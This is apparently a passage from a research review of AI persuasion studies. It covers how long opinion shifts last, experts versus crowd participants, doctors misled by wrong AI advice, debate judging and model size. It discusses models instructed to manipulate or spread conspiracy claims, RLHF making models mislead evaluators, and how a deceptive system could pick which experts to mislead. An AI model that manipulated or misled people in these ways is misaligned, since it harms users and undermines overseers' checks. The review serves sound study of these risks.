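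Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human effect. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to be less durable when people adopt them without much thought, which the AI's long, rapid messages may have encouraged. There was no sign of faster fading, although the human effect was so small by the follow-up that a moderate difference in either direction would have been hard to see.

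About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

For a charity, however, the first donation counts even if the donor gives nothing the second time. The same is true of a signature on a petition, or of a vote if the conversation happens on election day. How much retention matters therefore depends on how soon people act. These results should discourage someone who hopes to win an election with a single conversation months earlier, but they are irrelevant to a scammer who needs a bank transfer within the hour.

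### Beliefs about facts

AI conversations seem to have longer-lasting effects when they correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, which took just over eight minutes on average. In the first experiment, with about 760 participants, this lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

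The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points in either direction. If the control group's belief also didn't change, at least 86% of the effect must have remained.

About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original level of belief. The effect was still 12.7 points, or 76% of the immediate effect of 16.8 points. If everyone who completed the follow-up had kept the full effect, this estimate would have been about 14.4 points (0.86 × 16.8), so the effect had probably shrunk slightly among them. The true effect could be below 12.7 points if some of the missing people had become more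 convinced of their theory than they were at the start, but this would have to be common to change the conclusion, which isn't very plausible.

The effect faded more in a smaller experiment with a similar design, reported in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. The 375 participants held misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Some discussed their most strongly held misconception with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against it. Others read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a third group talked with the AI about something unrelated. The table gives the average belief of those who answered every survey.

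| Belief in the misconception (0 to 100) | Before | Right after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arguing against it | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| AI on a neutral topic | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Among people who discussed the misconception, belief in it fell by 38.9 points at first and was still 34.1 points below its starting level after two months, so 88% of the fall remained. But the gap between them and the neutral group shrank from 33.1 points to 18.3, so only 55% of the effect remained when measured against that group. Two thirds of that shrinkage came from the neutral group, whose belief fell by 10 points over the two months although nobody had argued with them.

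The neutral group's ratings may have fallen for several reasons. The experiment used the statement each person had rated highest, and the highest of a person's 16 ratings is likely to be a little lower the next time. Some people may also have looked up the statements after seeing them in several surveys. Whatever the reason, ratings would probably have fallen in the same way among the people who discussed their misconception, so we can't attribute all of the 34 points to the AI. Without a control group at follow-up, Corbett and Tangen would have overestimated how much of the AI's effect lasted.

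Uneven dropout makes the 55% figure only approximate. By two months, 20% of the neutral group had left, compared with 11% of those who discussed their misconception. The people who left had started with similar levels of belief to those who stayed, but their beliefs may have changed differently afterwards. A rough calculation in the style of Lee bounds, using the published spread of the ratings and assuming a bell curve, gives a range of about 14 to 26 points for the adjusted gap of 20 points, so some of the effect almost certainly lasted.

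Corbett and Tangen also conclude that the effects of the AI and the textbook passage converged over time, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after two months. The averages don't really support this. Among people who answered every survey, the AI group was 9.9 points below the textbook group right after the session and 9.4 points below it two months later. Adjusting for starting beliefs reduced the later difference to 8.1 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 17.3. The experiment was too small to show whether the AI's advantage over the textbook had shrunk.

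So between half and nearly all of the effect on factual beliefs lasted for two months, while little more than a third of the effect on political opinions lasted for one month. One explanation is that a good factual argument can settle a question. Someone who learns that brain scans show activity throughout the brain has little reason to go back to believing that we use only 10% of it. But someone who hears a good case for a housing policy will probably soon hear a good case against it. The studies also differed in their models, participants and the strength of people's initial views, so the type of belief may not be the reason.

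### An effect that vanished and an effect that seemed to grow

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used GPT-4.1 to try to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on a political issue. Afterwards, the difference in warmth participants felt toward the two parties was 5.3 points smaller among those who had talked with an opponent who agreed with them than among those who had talked with a member of their own party who agreed with them. The first group also saw a 9.6-point smaller gap between the two parties' distances from their own position on the issue.

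At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the 1,983 participants (82%) completed a second survey, and the researchers found no sign of uneven dropout. Nearly all of the differences were no longer statistically significant. The exception was that people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue, by 3.9 points, down from 5.4 at first.

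An effect can lose statistical significance without disappearing. If 40% of the 5.3-point effect had survived, the follow-up could easily have missed the remaining 2 points or so, because the margin of error was 1.7 points even in the full sample. But 40% of the 9.6-point effect would be nearly 4 points, which a sample this large should usually detect. That effect therefore seems to have faded faster than the opinion shifts in the UK study, perhaps because daily political news reminds people how they usually see the other party.

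At the other extreme, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, describe effects that grew over two weeks. They asked 53 people, mostly of student age, to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a chatbot that talked about something other than morality. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

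The growth mostly disappears once the control scenarios are taken into account. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. But ratings of the control scenarios also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Relative to the control, the chatbot lowered ratings by 0.47 points both times, so about 100% of the effect remained after two weeks.

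When the chatbot argued for stricter standards, ratings rose slightly further between the two surveys, from 4.44 to 4.67. That result comes from only 26 people, and the researchers found no significant change between the immediate and later ratings in either direction. The evidence is better described as showing no fading over two weeks than as showing growth.

Even the immediate effect may be partly an artefact. The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even without persuasion, so some ratings would have moved in the chatbot's direction anyway. Average ratings in the control scenarios were near the middle of the scale, so those scenarios wouldn't show this shift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a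 larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction of the chatbot's argument would be more convincing.

### How fast does the effect fade?

It is tempting to combine the two UK studies into a curve. If 40% of the effect survived the first month and the same share survived every later month, the amount left after ten months would be:

*0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%*

For an initial effect of 12.9 points, that is about a thousandth of a point. The researchers found that 14% of the effect remained, more than a thousand times as much. Chance can't account for the difference, because even at the bottom of the interval, where 3% remained, the effect would have kept about 71% of its size in an average month.

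The effect therefore cannot fade at a constant 60% a month, unless it behaved very differently in the two studies. Several other patterns would fit the results, and they differ in how much of the effect lasts in the long run.

| Possible pattern | After 1 month | After 10 months | After 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of what is left fades every month | 40% | 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| 60% fades in the first month, then 11% a month | 40% | 14% | 4% |
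| 14% never fades, and the rest fades by 70% a month | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| 18% of what is left fades every month | 82% | 14% | 2% |

In both the second and third patterns, the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly, which is roughly what we would expect if a conversation has two kinds of effect. Some of the shift might depend on details that people soon forget, and the rest on an argument that they remember or have adopted. The two patterns agree closely at one month and at ten months, so only a later survey could distinguish them.

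In the last pattern, the effect in the 2026 study fades by a steady 18% a month, leaving 82% after one month, when the earlier study found about 40%. This is possible because nobody surveyed the 2026 participants at one month. The earlier study used GPT-4o, while the 2026 study used six models, most of them newer, and topics that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. The 2026 follow-up also combined conversations from five months earlier with conversations from ten months earlier. Fading that slows down seems the most likely explanation, since memory often works that way, but the evidence for it is a comparison of one figure from each of two experiments that differed in many ways.

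A better test would survey people from a single experiment at several different times. Surveying everyone repeatedly could change their answers, as may have happened with the psychology misconceptions. Researchers could avoid this by randomly dividing participants into three groups and surveying each group once, after a week, a month or ten months.

*Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants discussed the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with one of four AI models over four weeks. The researchers measured persuasion at each session. The data can show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, but they are less useful for measuring how fast an effect fades, because each new conversation may reinforce it before the next measurement.

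### Does a lasting effect rule out politeness?

Participants' wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the 1.9-point difference that Hackenburg and colleagues still found after ten months. Both groups answered the same questions in the same survey, and by then few people would have remembered the exact number they had chosen.

Politeness could still explain some of the 11 points that disappeared, and the more it explains, the larger the share of real persuasion that lasted. If half of the original 12.9 points was politeness that vanished as soon as the session ended, the real change of opinion was 6.45 points, and the remaining 1.9 points are 29% of it.

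People may also want to be consistent, so someone who remembers telling a researcher that the chatbot had changed their mind might feel obliged to repeat that answer. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots and judged the dilemmas again two weeks later without the AI. The researchers argue that a gap of this length separates views people have made their own from short-lived compliance. The gap also makes it harder to remember 20 separate answers, although people could still remember which general approach the chatbot had favoured.

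Kim and colleagues went further by presenting their follow-up as an unrelated study. Participants who believed this had no reason to be consistent with their earlier answers or to please the same researchers. Most of the effects had disappeared by then. The one that remained was a greater sense of distance from one's own party on an issue, which is difficult to explain as politeness. Other researchers could copy this method fairly cheaply, for example by placing the original questions among many others in a survey with a different name.

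### Correcting false beliefs before they can last

Researchers can't ethically leave people believing that the government is spraying them with chemicals, though they can leave them with a new opinion about housing. So when Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories in 2026, they corrected the misinformation in the same session. Participants first read that the AI might have misled them and answered questions to check that they had understood this. They then talked with a second AI instructed to identify the specific false claims they had heard and correct each one in detail.

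In the first experiment, this debrief lowered belief by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. In the second, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 below the starting level. (Belief in the first experiment had initially risen by 13.7 points, which would put the final level about 4 points below the start rather than 5.8. The calculations may have used slightly different statistical models.) Costello and colleagues conclude that people can recover from AI-induced false beliefs, at least when they are corrected immediately.

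The debrief benefited participants by removing the false belief, but it also made it impossible to see how long that belief would have lasted. A survey of the same people two months later would have measured the combined effect of a persuasive falsehood and a thorough correction, and most people whom a chatbot deceives in everyday life won't receive such a correction.

Some of the 17.7-point change after the debrief may also be a demand effect. The researchers had just told participants that the AI might have misled them and that some of its statements were false, so everyone knew which way the next rating was supposed to go. No group heard the misinformation without receiving the debrief, so there is no comparison group.

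The researchers chose at random whether the AI argued for or against each participant's theory, so the two groups can also be compared. Those who heard only the arguments against it ended 12.1 points below their starting level of belief in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. Those who heard the misinformation and then the correction ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. The correction more than reversed the misinformation's effect, but these participants were still between 6 and 10 points more inclined to believe the theory than those who heard only the arguments against it.

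Part of this gap may come from the conversations themselves, because the debriefing AI had to correct particular claims while the other one could use any argument against the theory. It may also reflect the continued influence effect, in which misinformation keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse fire started near a cupboard full of oil paint, and later learn that the cupboard was empty. Many remember the correction, yet still mention paint when asked why the smoke was so thick. One explanation is that the correction removes the cause of the fire from their account of events without supplying a new one. Another is that the original claim still feels familiar after people have forgotten the correction.

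Corbett and Tangen cite earlier research on this problem when they discuss why their tutoring effect faded. People who had discussed their misconception with the AI believed it slightly more after two months than after ten days, though still much less than at the start. The same could happen after a debrief. A participant who leaves the laboratory less convinced of a conspiracy theory than when they arrived might remember some of the AI's invented evidence a few months later but forget that it was invented.

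If the AI misled people with true statements, there may be no false claims to correct, so the debrief would have to supply the context the AI left out.

The other follow-ups don't tell us how long an uncorrected false belief would last. Perhaps 40% of the effect would remain after a month if it behaved like a change of opinion about a policy, or nearly all of it might remain after two months if it behaved like the loss of belief in a conspiracy theory. The result could also fall between or outside these estimates. A person who has given up a false belief will find support for the new view in any encyclopedia, while someone who has just acquired one may soon come across a correction, or may find an online community that supplies more reasons to believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth could have an advantage in producing lasting changes, because the AI produced very large changes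 more often when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for one, but they say this needs more research.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with little harm by using trivial false claims. An AI could persuade people that goldfish forget everything within a few seconds, or that a small town is a century older than it is, and the researchers could correct the mistake a month later instead of the same day. Participants could agree in advance that some of what they heard might be false and that they would learn the truth at the end. This warning might make them more suspicious than ordinary users, and people may forget trivia sooner than claims they care about. For more serious falsehoods, researchers could correct everyone immediately, then compare them months later with people who had never heard the claim to measure how much of the deception survived the correction.

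## Crowd participants, specialists and expert judges

An expert can be the persuader, the target or the judge in a persuasion experiment. As the persuader, a nuclear engineer would argue to strangers that a reactor design is safe. As the target, she would hear an AI argue this and might come to believe it. As an expert judge, she would read the AI's argument and mark its mistakes. An AI that persuades strangers better than she does may still be unable to deceive her about reactors.

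The "expert humans" in the 2026 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues were all persuaders. The debating champions and canvassers were less effective than AI at changing the opinions of online survey participants. The study doesn't show that an AI could change a debating champion's mind, let alone a housing economist's view about housing.

### Who the targets usually are

The usual targets, paid online participants and students, take part under conditions that differ from everyday use. For their first experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 140 psychology undergraduates and dropped 17, mostly for failing attention checks. They also told the students not to look anything up. Both rules make sense in an experiment, but ordinary users may skim a chatbot's reply or check it in another tab. Either habit could make persuasion weaker outside the laboratory, especially when the claim is false.

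In the 2026 UK study, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among targets who knew little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew a lot. Of the 14 characteristics the researchers tested, only prior knowledge and initial opinion made a statistically significant difference to the lead. AI was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 subgroups.

These figures measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how far the AI moved anyone, so they don't show that knowledge protects people from AI. Suppose an AI moves people with little knowledge by 15 points and a human persuader moves them by 8, a gap of 7 points. Among well-informed people, the gap would shrink to 5.4 points if both persuaders became about a quarter less effective. It would also shrink to 5.4 if the AI still moved them by 15 points and the human moved them by 9.6, in which case knowledge would give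 no protection from the AI. Also, a survey participant who knows more about housing than other participants is probably not a housing economist.

People also differ in their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on it resisted persuasion best, and that flattery was the persuaders' tactic most closely associated with success. The high scorers did not necessarily have better discernment. In the headline experiment by Danry and colleagues, reflective thinkers were not reliably protected. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the test in that experiment measures how well people solve tricky problems rather than how much they like thinking.

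### One experiment in three countries

In Google DeepMind's study of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The study compared results across these countries and across three topics: public policy, investment and health supplements.

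Participants gave a first rating, then either read one-sided information cards or had a conversation of at least five turns with the model. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and instructed it not to deceive, and instructed the other to use manipulative tactics. After a second rating, participants had two chances to act on their view. In the United States, for example, they could give up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group, or stake a $1 bonus on the investment strategy they had just chosen. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained the deception at the end.

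The table shows the study's counts as percentages. The "Changed sides" row covers only people who started on the side opposite the one the cards or the AI promoted, and the other rows cover everyone.

| | Information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
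| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effect on investment decisions. It also changed more minds about policy than the cards did, and got more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses. The differences in donations, requests for an adviser and supplement trials could be due to chance. On health, the version with a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had (50% against 58%). Participants rated that version's knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 on policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards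 on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

On its own, the petition result may overstate how effectively the AI got people to act. Each participant saw a petition matching the view they held at the end, and a signature counted only if the cards or the AI had promoted that view. The AI could therefore raise the figure by persuading more people, even if those who agreed were no more likely to sign. If we assume that nobody who started on the promoted side left it, about 49% of those who ended there signed after reading the cards, compared with 52% after talking with the manipulative AI. By this estimate, about 60% of the increase in signing came from more people agreeing, and the rest came from a higher signing rate among those who agreed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, by contrast, everyone saw a petition whether or not the AI had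 convinced them, so attitudes and signing could change independently.

Results differed across the three countries, mainly between India and the other two. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were statistically significant, while most comparisons between the UK and the US were not. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to take the actions on offer. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including the roughly one third who only read cards. They therefore show that responses to the task as a whole differed by country, perhaps because of the local policies and bonuses, or because of how people use rating scales. To show that Indians are more or less susceptible to AI, researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and card groups across countries.

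### Counting manipulative messages

Having raters count manipulative messages can't replace measuring their effect, though it would be much cheaper than running an experiment with thousands of people. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, the far more manipulative version of the AI changed hardly any more minds. On health, the instructions to manipulate did make the AI more persuasive, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we don't know whether the tactics were responsible.

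Individual tactics were also poor predictors of success. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while blaming an outside group or raising doubts about sources such as the news media was associated with more change in belief. But the model chose when to use each tactic. If it used guilt mainly when someone was resisting, guilt would be associated with failure even if it helped a little. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be chance findings.

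For a study of deception, the list of tactics is a bigger problem than the correlations. The eight tactics include false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform, but not ordinary false statements of fact, so a chatbot that misquoted an accident statistic without using any of the listed tactics would not add to the count.

Raters also disagree about what belongs in the count. The researchers used a language model for the counting. It matched the labels of professors who study manipulation and persuasion about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. In a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between the professors and the language model was 0.15 out of 1, a little better than chance, while agreement between the professors and laypeople was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

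### Winning a debate

Debate judges' verdicts on arguments are easy to mistake for evidence that the judges were persuaded. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 six-turn text debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters picked a winner in each anonymised debate and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

The AI won 51.2% of the time. That must be a share of individual verdicts (256 of 500), since counting one winner for each of the 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. The margin of error is at least 4 percentage points either way, and could be nearly 10 if the five raters of each debate usually agreed. The AI was therefore about as good as these debaters, and its average score put it sixth out of 21. It generally did better than humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no better on most matters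 of substance, such as evidence and originality.

A side wins in this format when the rater thinks it argued better. A rater might start out supporting a motion at 70 out of 100, hear the human argue for it and the AI against, and end at 60 but still think the human made the better case. The AI would lose that debate even though it moved the rater's opinion by 10 points. Another rater might admire the AI's clear prose and give it the win without changing their opinion at all.

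Belluzzo and colleagues asked for the raters' own views before and after, which tended to shift towards whichever side they picked as the winner. Good debating may have persuaded them, but raters may also have picked the side that had already moved them, or adjusted their views to match their verdict. Even a reliable shift would be hard to attribute to one debater. If the AI moves a rater down by 10 points and the human moves them back up by 8, the net change is only 2 points, although both were persuasive.

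The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2026 UK study, in which AI beat elite debaters. Llama 3.1 is an older model, and in the UK study only the target was there to answer the AI's arguments. A voter alone with a campaign's chatbot is in a similar position to that target, while a committee that hears from both sides is closer to the debate raters.

### Doctors who receive honest but wrong advice

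Much of the evidence about specialists as targets comes from medicine. Doctors are already exposed to AI advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI's safety in medical consultations, reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. In most experiments with doctors, the AI is meant to give correct advice and sometimes fails, so the experiments measure how doctors handle unintentional errors rather than deception.

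*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Nearly half had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The doctors marked whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers.

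Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor gave up the right answer. How often this happened depended on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported CORA.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
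| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

About two thirds of the doctors who had been right abandoned their answer when a wrong answer seemed to have support, but almost none did when it didn't seem to have any. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the supportive sources at random. A wrong answer that comes with a convincing source may also be more plausible in itself, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

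The doctors had good reason to trust CORA when a source seemed to support it. In the 144 such cases where only CORA or the doctor was right, CORA was right in 121. Even when no source seemed to support it, CORA was right more often than the doctor (50 of 75). From these counts, a doctor who copied all of CORA's answers would have scored 87.5%, higher than the doctors scored when they also used their own judgement. A rule such as "trust the AI when its sources check out" makes doctors more accurate on average, but leaves them vulnerable to error when the AI is wrong and looks right.

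Two other medical studies give a mixed picture of whether specialists notice errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from a language model often left their own answer unchanged or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimated effect was very large but very uncertain, with an odds ratio interval of about 6 to nearly 5,900. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong.

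*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with an AI system called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses, which leaves out anything they missed, and often described the errors as mild. According to the study, they usually identified such errors when they oversaw the system, and assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. They also found that AMIE would correct itself when asked about an error. A deceptive system might defend the error instead, as GPT-5 did when Jones and colleagues told it to argue for wrong answers.

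### When someone plants the errors

In a second kind of medical experiment, researchers deliberately insert mistakes into the AI's suggestions. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial that gave physicians written cases to diagnose and the option of consulting GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. One group received error-free suggestions for its six cases, and the other received suggestions containing clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite the training.

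Only about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, so the group averages include some who never saw its advice. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, the average effect on them was about 1.4 times the difference between the groups (1 ÷ 0.7).

An older experiment shows that experience can help radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

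Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The "AI" gave only a category and no argument for it, so the experiment is good evidence about deference to a trusted machine but weak evidence about whether specialists can see through a misleading explanation.

Experience also seems to matter in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. In one simulated diagnosis study it describes, 223 healthcare professionals did worse with incorrect AI advice than with no AI advice.

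Planting an error in a piece of advice is a mild form of deception, because nothing defends the error if the doctor objects. A deceptive system could answer objections, choose sources that seem to support the error, and decide when to mislead.

The dermatology results suggest that choosing when to mislead could matter a lot. Going by Chanda and colleagues' counts, CORA was wrong in 20% of the decisions where the doctor had also been wrong at first, but in only 9% where the doctor had been right. Its honest mistakes tended to fall on questions that doctors already found difficult. Of its 92 wrong answers, 44 went to doctors who were already wrong. A system that set out to deceive could concentrate on doctors who were initially right. Experiments with honest mistakes may therefore underestimate how much harm such a system could do with the same number of wrong answers.

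### Mathematicians and programmers as judges

Unlike these doctors, mathematicians who grade AI-written proofs know that their task is to find errors, which makes it easier, though it can still be difficult. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) discusses First Proof, in which mathematicians graded full AI proofs of questions they had set themselves. One false claim early in a proof can ruin the result even if every later step follows from it, and the error may not be visible in the text. Checking the references won't catch it if the proof cites nothing for that claim. Mathematicians who set the question have an advantage over those reading an unfamiliar proof, because they presumably know how the argument should go.

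Human graders make mistakes. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) compares judges of AI-written proofs and gives human graders a score of 90.4. If that is the percentage of proofs graded correctly, about one verdict in ten was wrong, but we can't tell from the score how many of those mistakes were bad proofs accepted as correct. The proofs came from *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), where models were told to explain every step and use only well-known theorems, which should make errors easier to find than in an ordinary research paper.

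Language models are an unreliable substitute for expert graders. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, human experts took marks off for circular reasoning and unstated assumptions that language models let pass. One proof about networks was valid only if every point was connected to the rest, but it didn't state this assumption. A human expert gave it half marks, while the language models failed to penalise the omission properly. The models sometimes identified a fatal error and still gave generous partial credit. A language model may therefore misjudge whether an AI's reasoning could fool an expert.

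People also have trouble spotting omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment on flawed chains of AI reasoning, found that participants had more difficulty noticing a missing step than other kinds of error. Participants who agreed with the AI's answer were also less likely to examine its reasoning. A specialist might catch an error in an argument for a surprising conclusion and miss the same error in an argument for something they already believed.

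Training can make a model's wrong answers harder to spot without anybody intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied RLHF, a common method that trains models to produce answers people approve of. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer. After this training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The models are now old, and longer checks might have caught more errors. The result is still a useful example of something between an honest mistake and an instructed lie, because nobody told the models to mislead but the training rewarded them for answers that looked right.

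### Comparing specialists with laypeople

The dermatologists kept a right answer 65% of the time when CORA disagreed with it, while GPT-5 talked people into false answers to reasoning questions 63% of the time in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues. The difference could come from expertise, from the questions or from the conversation. The doctors read one answer and its sources, while the other participants spent up to five minutes with an AI that argued back.

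The medical experiments tested only health professionals, so they can't separate these explanations either. To do so, researchers would have to give specialists and laypeople the same misleading material, on topics both inside and outside the specialists' field. If dermatologists resisted false claims about skin disease better than the public, the difference could come from their greater education and practice at reading evidence, which might also help them resist false claims about bridges.

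One solution is to recruit people from two professions and test everyone on both subjects. For example, dermatologists and structural engineers could each discuss claims about skin disease and about buildings with an AI. Each participant would be a specialist on one subject and a layperson on the other. The invented figures below show how much more often each group accepts false claims after talking with the AI than after a neutral chat.

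| Invented results | False claims about skin disease | False claims about buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 15 points | 40 points |
| Engineers | 35 points | 20 points |

The protection from expertise is the average difference between the unfamiliar and the familiar subject:

*½ × [(40 − 15) + (35 − 20)] = 20 points*

If dermatologists were more sceptical about everything, both figures in their row would fall and the result would stay the same. The same is true if everyone found the claims about buildings easier to believe. Adding a third group from a crowd-working site could show whether results from the usual participants also apply to educated people outside their own field.

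The AI would also have to argue for true claims, so that researchers could measure how well participants tell true claims from false ones. For each false claim, some participants could see the kind of explanation a model gives when it makes the mistake honestly, and others could talk with a model instructed to defend the claim. Researchers could also vary how much time participants have and whether they may look things up. Specialists probably benefit more from extra time and from looking things up, because they know what to check.

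Recruiting enough specialists would be the main obstacle. To tell a 50% acceptance rate from a 40% one with an 80% chance of success, researchers need about 385 answers for each rate. If each participant judges 16 claims, half of them false and half in their own field, they provide four answers about false claims in the familiar field and four in the unfamiliar one. Around 96 specialists would be enough if all the answers were independent, but the real number would be higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other and the study would also need a control group. Relying on the AI's unintentional mistakes would be much less efficient, because the 46 dermatologists gave Chanda and colleagues only 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong.

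## Comparing models over time

Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns what future models could do. To find out whether models are becoming more persuasive, researchers can compare larger models with smaller ones, or newer models with older ones. Both comparisons have found increases, but these are small enough that a change in an experiment's design can easily create or hide one. Nearly all of the increases are in how much models shift opinions, so they are weak evidence about deception.

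### Larger models

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran one of the first comparisons. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), they measured how much people agreed with a claim before and after reading a single argument for it. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions a similar result, that ChatGPT had a stronger effect than its predecessor GPT-3 when writing targeted political messages. But successive generations usually differ in both size and training, so these comparisons can't show which made the newer models more persuasive.

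Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tried to isolate size. They had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 US adults. The openly available models all received the same extra training, so they differed mainly in size, which the researchers measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the gain from making a model ten times larger was:

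*1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points*

The returns to model size diminish sharply. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, but adding another 2.9 takes a model with 700 billion.

The smallest models did badly partly because they couldn't do the task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for these scores, a model's size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The largest models already had perfect scores, so the researchers predicted that making models larger would do little to make single messages more persuasive. The analysis, which they hadn't planned in advance, is good evidence about why a tiny model is unpersuasive, but weaker evidence about whether the next large model will be more persuasive than the last.

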